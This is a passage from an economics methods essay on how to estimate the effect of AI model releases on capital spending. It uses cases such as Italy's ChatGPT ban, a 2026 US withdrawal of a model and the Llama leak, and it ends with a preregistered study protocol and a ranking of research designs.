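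Total use on OpenRouter is a poor test of this because it grew from 12 billion tokens a week to 164 trillion, or about 7% a week. At that rate, use rises by nearly a third in four weeks whether or not a particular model is released. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models by changing one line of code, and its data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly. Even on OpenRouter, the speed of switching varies by task. A leading model's share of programming work halves in nine weeks and its share of role-play in seven months, while its share of translation does not decline.

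### Claude Opus 4.6 and the forecasts for 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Six weeks earlier, *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (IEEE ComSoc, 2025) reported that analysts widely expected the five largest spenders' capex to exceed $600 billion in 2026. A week after the release, *AI Capex 2026* (Patience, 2026) put the same five companies' plans at $660–690 billion. A researcher who compared only these two figures would conclude that the model raised expected spending by up to $90 billion, or 15%.

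Between the two dates, however, four of the five companies reported results. Meta announced plans to spend $115–135 billion on 28 January, and Alphabet announced $175–185 billion a week later. Amazon announced about $200 billion on the day Claude Opus 4.6 came out. Adding an estimate of at least $140 billion for Microsoft brings the total to about $640 billion, and Oracle's $50 billion brings it to $690 billion. The later figure is therefore mostly the sum of the companies' own plans, which managers had probably settled before the release.

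A better comparison would use only the forecasts for Microsoft and Meta, from 4 February to 12 February. Both companies reported a week before the release, so analysts had time to absorb their results. But analysts might still have raised their forecasts for Microsoft after seeing Amazon's plan. The likely effect is also small. If a release adds 0.6%, it would raise the two companies' combined spending of $265 billion by about $1.6 billion, while Meta's own spending range was $20 billion wide.

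Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025, almost three weeks after the big spenders had last reported results. *The Four Horsemen* reports that Alphabet raised its 2025 spending forecast from $85 billion to $91–93 billion at the end of October. Meta said at the same time that its spending would grow by notably more in 2026. Analysts' forecasts made before those reports would be the wrong baseline for measuring the release's effect, but forecasts from mid-November would already include the news. The remaining problem is that Anthropic's contract with Microsoft was announced on the day of the release, which gave analysts a separate reason to raise their forecasts.

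## Research designs that support stronger causal claims

Comparing spending before and after a release gives weak evidence because labs choose the dates and release something almost every month, often alongside other AI news. A researcher can avoid some of these problems by finding a change in access that the lab did not choose, by following one model as its weights become public, or by fixing every analysis decision before the next releases come out. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu conclude that, over long periods, a natural comparison group is far better than any model of expected returns. Each design needs a treatment (the thing that changed), a comparison group and an assumption that connects them.

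### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy because the country's data protection authority had found that it broke privacy law. A security flaw had recently let some users see other people's chat histories. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and letting people object to the use of their data for training. Because the regulator acted on privacy grounds and gave no warning, the timing of the block probably had nothing to do with Italian companies' prospects.

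In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) used Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT to study how losing access affected companies' returns. They compared 228 Italian companies with 228 companies elsewhere in the EU and in Britain, matched on industry, size and profitability. They counted companies as exposed to ChatGPT if they belonged to the information sector or to professional, scientific and technical services. The design assumes that, without the ban, the gap in returns between exposed and other companies would have been the same in Italy as elsewhere. During the ban, the returns of exposed companies relative to other companies were 8.7 percentage points lower in Italy than elsewhere.

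About half of that difference comes from the comparison countries. Exposed companies there outperformed the others by 4.7%, so exposed Italian companies were only about 4% behind other Italian ones. The comparison countries were also somewhat affected, since French, Spanish and German authorities announced investigations of ChatGPT in April. Using only British companies as the comparison gave similar results.

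The estimate also looks too large for such a short ban. If a company is worth 15 times its annual earnings, losing all its profits for four weeks lowers its value by about 0.5%. Slower work that April therefore cannot explain an effect of 4% or 9%. The exposed shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT came back, so investors may have feared lasting restrictions on AI in Italy. If so, the study measures the cost of expected regulation more than the value of the model.

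News about particular companies could also explain the result. The information sector includes telephone companies as well as software firms, and the regression gives large companies more weight, so news about one big phone company could strongly affect the estimate. Bertomeu and colleagues tested one placebo event, Moody's decision in August 2022 to lower its outlook for Italy's credit rating, and found no similar pattern. Repeating the test on many earlier four-week periods would be better.

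Italy's ChatGPT ban did not fully cut off access to generative AI. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian software developers' output fell by about half for two business days, then recovered as they found ways around the block. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that uses OpenAI's models, kept working throughout, according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024).

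*Beyond Code* (2025) treats the ban and its end as two separate events, comparing Italian developers with French and Portuguese ones. If an effect doesn't reverse when access returns, something other than losing access probably caused it.

*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that financial analysts based in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during Italy's ChatGPT ban than foreign analysts covering the same companies. News about a company reaches both groups, so it cannot easily explain the difference.

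Researchers have used the ban to study developers' output, share prices, analysts and trading costs, and each new outcome they test adds another chance of a false positive. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) collected 324 papers that rely on 13 natural experiments, about 25 per experiment.

The Italian studies can support a claim about how access to a closed model affects companies that use AI, relative to other companies. They provide almost no evidence about data centres, because one country's users account for a small part of the demand for computing.

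### The American order of June 2026

A US government order went further in June 2026 and led to the worldwide withdrawal of a leading model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June. On Friday 12 June it received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5, and it switched both off for all customers to comply, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the government relaxed the controls.

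Investors had no precedent to help them anticipate the directive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites legal commentators who considered it the first use of export controls against access to a running model. The directive arrived at 5:21 pm, after the American exchanges had closed, so shares could first respond on Monday 15 June.

But the order was less independent of the market than Italy's. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told officials that researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information useful for cyberattacks. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, also traces the order to a phone call from Jassy. Amazon spends more on data centres than any other company and owns part of Anthropic, so the order was also news about relations between the two companies.

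The timing of the withdrawal was poor for a study of share prices. The Nasdaq rose 3.07% on 15 June, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks extend gains as oil tumbles on Iran deal* (2026) attributed the market's gains to easing tension in the Middle East and a frenzy in technology shares. SpaceX, which had joined the exchange the previous Friday, rose almost another 20%. A researcher who studied only that day could mistake these gains for an effect of withdrawing the best coding model.

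A longer window includes more news directly relevant to AI spending. On 22 June, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia all fell while investors questioned the returns on data centres, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026). Three days later, the memory-chip maker Micron rose more than 15% on record results, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as mega-cap tech weakness offsets chip rally* (2026).

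At least one study has used the withdrawal, but to measure coding work rather than investment. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) follows users of Anthropic's Claude Code who lost Fable 5 and later regained it. Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on a standard coding test, against 69.2% for Opus 4.8, which many of these users switched to. The paper argues that a rival explanation would have to affect only Fable 5 users, start on 12 June and end on 1 July. This argument is strong for coding, where users of other models provide the comparison, but much weaker for share prices, which respond to news about the future rather than to whether the model is available that day.

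Use of other models is the closest available link to computing demand. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post based on OpenRouter's data, shows that Anthropic's weekly traffic fell from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week of Fable 5's release to 5.63 trillion at the end of June, while the platform's total rose from 29 trillion to 32 trillion. But the Chinese lab Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16–17 June, and it soon had 6.7% of the traffic, so the figures cannot distinguish users who lost Fable 5 from users who would have tried GLM-5.2 anyway.

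Analysts' capex forecasts from 12 June to 1 July would be a better outcome to measure than share prices, because none of the four largest spenders reported results in those weeks. If forecasts fell after the withdrawal and recovered after the restoration, the model's availability would be a plausible cause. But the effect of losing the model for 19 days would be weak evidence of the effect of never having had it.

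Labs also withdraw older models on published schedules. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on 15 June 2026, the Monday when investors first responded to the order. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examines 3,933 software changes in which developers moved away from retired models. An estimated 82% came after the shutdown date, and only 8% of those that named a new model moved to a different provider. Labs announce retirements weeks or months ahead, so retirements can't be used to measure reactions to surprise news. They could still show whether total token use falls when a model is withdrawn, provided the lab did not retire it because demand was already shifting.

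### One model, restricted and then open

Llama's leak on Friday 3 March 2023 changed who could get the weights without changing the model. This separates openness from capability, which a comparison of different open and closed models cannot do. Meta had announced Llama a week earlier, so investors could already have learned how good it was. If q is the probability that investors gave to the weights becoming public, then

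reaction to the opening = (1 − q) × (V if open − V if restricted)

where V is the model's effect on a company's value. If q was 30% and a cloud company's shares fell 0.7%, openness itself cost the company 1%. The comparison is with the same company's returns on ordinary days, and the assumption is that investors learned nothing else that mattered in the window.

That assumption is hard to defend for more than four trading days, because Silicon Valley Bank disclosed heavy losses after the market closed on 8 March and GPT-4 came out on 14 March. Even within those four days, the Federal Reserve's chair told Congress that interest rates would probably rise further than officials had expected. At the illustrative volatility of 2.8% a day, Nvidia's shares would have had to move by about 11% over those four days for the result to be statistically significant. The leak probably added far less than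 that to any company's value, partly because Llama's licence still barred commercial use.

Labs could provide better cases by randomizing when they open a model. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, and xAI published the weights of Grok 1 four months after offering it as a closed model. A lab planning a similar delayed opening could draw the date at random from a six-month range and keep it secret. The date would then be unrelated to other news, so the design could support a claim about open versus closed releases. Signs of failure would include a price movement in the days before the opening, which would suggest a leak, and a new model from the same lab on the same day.

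Even if the date for opening a model's weights were chosen at random, a study would measure the effect of opening an ageing model. Zhang and colleagues found that the median leading model on OpenRouter loses half its revenue share within 12 weeks, so opening it after six months should matter less than opening it at launch. Rivals may also respond. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that American labs published open-weight models after R1, and a long event window would include the effects of such releases.

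### Companies with different exposure

Difference-in-differences compares the change in one group with the change in another. To apply it to capex, a researcher scores each company's exposure to AI before the release and fits

log Cᵢₜ = aᵢ + bₜ + θ × (xᵢ × Postₜ) + eᵢₜ

Here Cᵢₜ is the capex of company i in quarter t, xᵢ is its exposure, and Postₜ is 1 after the release and 0 before it. aᵢ accounts for lasting differences between companies, and bₜ accounts for anything that affects all of them in the same quarter. The treatment is the release, which matters more to companies with a higher xᵢ, and the less exposed companies are the comparison group. This design relies on the parallel trends assumption, which is that capex at more and less exposed companies would have grown at the same rate without the release.

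If the gap between the two groups was already widening before the release, the parallel-trends assumption has probably failed. This is usual for AI spending, because the hyperscalers and their suppliers have been growing much faster than other companies since 2023. Researchers can subtract the earlier trend, but they must then assume it would have continued at the same rate.

Cohn and colleagues warn that routine news probably distorts slow-moving outcomes badly too. Their remedy for share returns is a comparison with 199 earlier periods. Applying it to quarterly capex would require almost 50 years of data.

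Researchers can also check a result by replacing the measure of exposure with an unrelated one. Zhao repeated the study of R1 with words about tariffs in place of words about generative AI and found no significant effect. The same test would work for capex. If mentions of tariffs predicted spending as well as mentions of AI did, the AI score would probably reflect some general difference between companies.

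As in the earlier example of cloud companies A and B, this method can estimate only relative effects. The term bₜ absorbs any effect the release had on all companies equally, so the same θ could occur whether total capex rose, fell or stayed the same.

### Countries that get a model at different times

Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU on 13 July 2023, nearly four months after Americans could sign up. A study can use such a delay to compare AI investment in countries that gain access with investment in countries still waiting. Countries that already have access make a poor comparison, because their companies may still be adjusting to the model. The design assumes that the delay came from something like privacy rules and not from weak local demand, and that early access in one country did not affect companies in another.

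Releasing a model in one country probably also affects investment in countries without access, because companies trade and compete across borders. Suppose access raises software companies' investment by 5% in the country that gets the model and by 2% in a neighbouring country whose firms supply them, and has no effect elsewhere. Comparing the first country with its neighbour gives an estimated effect of 3 percentage points, while comparing it with a distant country gives 5 percentage points.

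Research on patents faces the same problem. In 1919 the US government let American companies use patents seized from German owners, in 336 of 7,248 classes of chemistry. Earlier research compared the licensed classes with all the others. *Doubly robust estimation of direct and spillover effects using multiple pre-treatment periods* (2026) separates the 1,594 unlicensed classes that were closely related to a licensed one from the 5,318 that were not, because inventors in related classes could have benefited too. A study of AI could similarly sort countries by how much they trade with those that have the model.

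*Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) compares two ways of handling spillovers, using a study of police guards and car theft on 876 city blocks. One compares guarded blocks only with blocks more than two blocks away. The other forecasts each block's thefts from its own history, so it doesn't need an unaffected comparison group, but past thefts must be a reliable basis for predicting what would have happened without guards. If nearby and distant comparison groups produce very different estimates, spillovers are the likely reason.

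Staggered access could support claims about how quickly companies adopt AI or about their relative share prices. It is poorly suited to studying data centres, because a request from France may run on servers in another country. It is also of little use for studying open releases, since anyone with an internet connection can download the weights on the first day.

### Asking finance chiefs and analysts

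The designs so far infer what a release changed. A survey asks the people who set or forecast budgets. Here the treatment is a hypothetical release, and each respondent provides the comparison by answering twice:

1. What do you expect the five companies to spend on capex, in total, in 2028?
2. What would you expect if a court order delayed this model by 12 months, with nothing else changed?

The second question specifies a court order because, if it said only "if the model is late", analysts might infer that the lab had run short of chips or money, which would be a separate reason to change the forecast. The June 2026 withdrawal makes such an order easy to imagine.

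A survey should ask a random half of respondents how an open version of a model would change capex, and ask the other half about a closed version. The difference between the two groups' answers then measures the expected effect of openness. As a placebo, the survey should also ask both groups about a minor update that should not affect capex. If respondents predict about the same change for the minor update as for a major model, they are probably giving the answer they think the researcher wants.

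This design can address total expected capex directly, because researchers can ask about the total and respondents can allow for rivalry and chip shortages. However, it measures stated beliefs. The finance chiefs of the five companies know the most, but American disclosure rules discourage them from sharing unpublished plans selectively, and they have reasons to sound confident in public. Analysts can answer more freely but have to guess what managers would do. In a survey of Chinese companies, Zhao asked whether they had deployed DeepSeek and what they meant to use it for, but not what they would have done without it.

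Sample size is less of a problem than with capex data. If the difference between an analyst's two answers typically varies by 3 percentage points, about 200 analysts would be enough to detect an average effect of 0.6%. That is more analysts than usually cover any one company, and the study would need even more because analysts who read the same research will make similar mistakes.

Researchers can check conditional forecasts if they collect them before a release. For example, they could ask forecasters what capex will be if a lab publishes a leading open-weight model by June, and what it will be if no lab does. They can later compare the forecast whose condition was met with actual spending. A large error in that forecast would be a reason to distrust the other.

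### A protocol for the next two years of releases

Registration means publishing a dated plan before the data exist. It stops a researcher from choosing the releases, windows and outcomes that give the best result, but it does not create a comparison group. The following plan could go on a public registry such as the Open Science Framework in January 2027 and cover releases from February 2027 to January 2029.

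1. **Events.** Admit labs by their standing on Arena, following the earlier rules for fixing a list in advance. Count every new numbered version of a flagship model, and admit a newcomer if its model ranks in the top ten within a week of release.
2. **Dates.** Date each release by public access, again following the earlier rules. Merge releases on the same or consecutive trading days.
3. **Surprise.** On the first trading day of each month, ask a fixed panel of forecasters for the chance that each lab will release a flagship model that month, its expected Arena rating, its price and the chance that its weights will be open. Quality surprise is the model's rating one week after release minus the median forecast.
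4. **Exposure.** Fix the lists of chipmakers, cloud companies, AI labs and companies with little connection to AI at the end of each quarter, before any of the next quarter's releases.
5. **Main outcomes.** Measure the return on the chipmakers and cloud companies minus that on the low-AI companies, over the event day and the next day. Also measure the change in analysts' average forecast of next year's total capex for the five largest spenders, from the day before the release to ten trading days after it.
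6. **Exclusions.** Leave a release out of the forecast test if any of the five spenders reports results in that window. Two people who have not seen the prices should list the other news in each window, and the study should report the results with and without the affected releases.
7. **Tests.** Compare each average with 5,000 sets of placebo dates that match the releases by month and weekday. With two main outcomes, call a result significant only if its p-value is below 2.5%. Test open against closed releases, and the link with quality surprise, as secondary questions.
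8. **Reporting.** Run the analysis once, in 2029, and publish it whatever it shows. Record any change to the plan before the next release.

The table applies these rules to five past releases, as a rehearsal.

| Release | Weights | Event day | Other news in the two-day window | Usable for the forecast test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 21 January 2025 | Stargate | No, because the big spenders reported soon after |
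| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18 November 2025 | Anthropic's contract with Microsoft | Yes, with a warning |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 5 February 2026 | Alphabet's and Amazon's spending plans | No |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 17 June 2026 | Federal Reserve decision, US–Iran agreement | Yes, with a warning |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 16 July 2026 | Company results, fighting with Iran | No, because the big spenders reported soon after |

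None of the five windows is free of other important news, and only two of the releases would count in the forecast test. Less famous releases may have quieter windows, but a researcher would probably still have to drop many events. If 20 remain, and the average capex forecast typically changes by 1% over such a window for other reasons, the study would have a reasonable chance of detecting an effect of about 0.6%, but not a smaller one. The earlier guess at the effect of one release was also 0.6%.

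Comparing open with closed releases is harder. If there were 30 closed and 16 open releases, and two-day returns typically varied by 2%, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.7% between the two kinds. The plan should therefore treat this comparison as a first estimate and continue it beyond 2029.

Anthropic's share price could also become an outcome. Its shares began trading in November 2026 and soon lost 14% in a wider fall in AI shares (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Sinks 14% on Day Two as AI Sell-Off Spreads*). The plan should add these shares only from about April 2027, when there will be 100 trading days of data for the estimation window.

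The protocol fails if placebo dates produce significant results much more than 2.5% of the time, or if the estimate depends on releases with other news in their windows. It would also fail if labs began timing releases around company results, because the releases left in the forecast test would no longer be typical.

### Which claims each design can reach

The table ranks the designs by how directly their strongest claim concerns capital spending, not by how credible their assumptions are. The design using the Italian ban would rank higher on credibility alone, because a regulator chose the date of the ban for reasons unrelated to investment.

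| Rank | Design | Strongest claim it can support | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Registered study | Releases change expected capex | Few windows without other news |
| 2 | Survey with two scenarios | Respondents expect a release to change total capex | Stated beliefs may not match decisions |
| 3 | Exposure-based difference-in-differences | Exposed companies' actual capex changes relative to that of others | Spending was already diverging |
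| 4 | One model becoming open | Openness changes share prices | No clean case so far |
| 5 | Withdrawn access | Losing a model changes the relative share prices of companies that use AI | Withdrawals are short and may signal wider regulation |
| 6 | Staggered availability | Access changes adoption or relative share prices across countries | Spillovers, and no use for open releases |

None of these designs yet identifies the effect of model releases on total AI investment. The registered study and the survey can address the total, but only through analysts' or managers' expectations. The other designs need a comparison group that the release affected less, and total investment has no such group because a major release reaches all the largest spenders at once.
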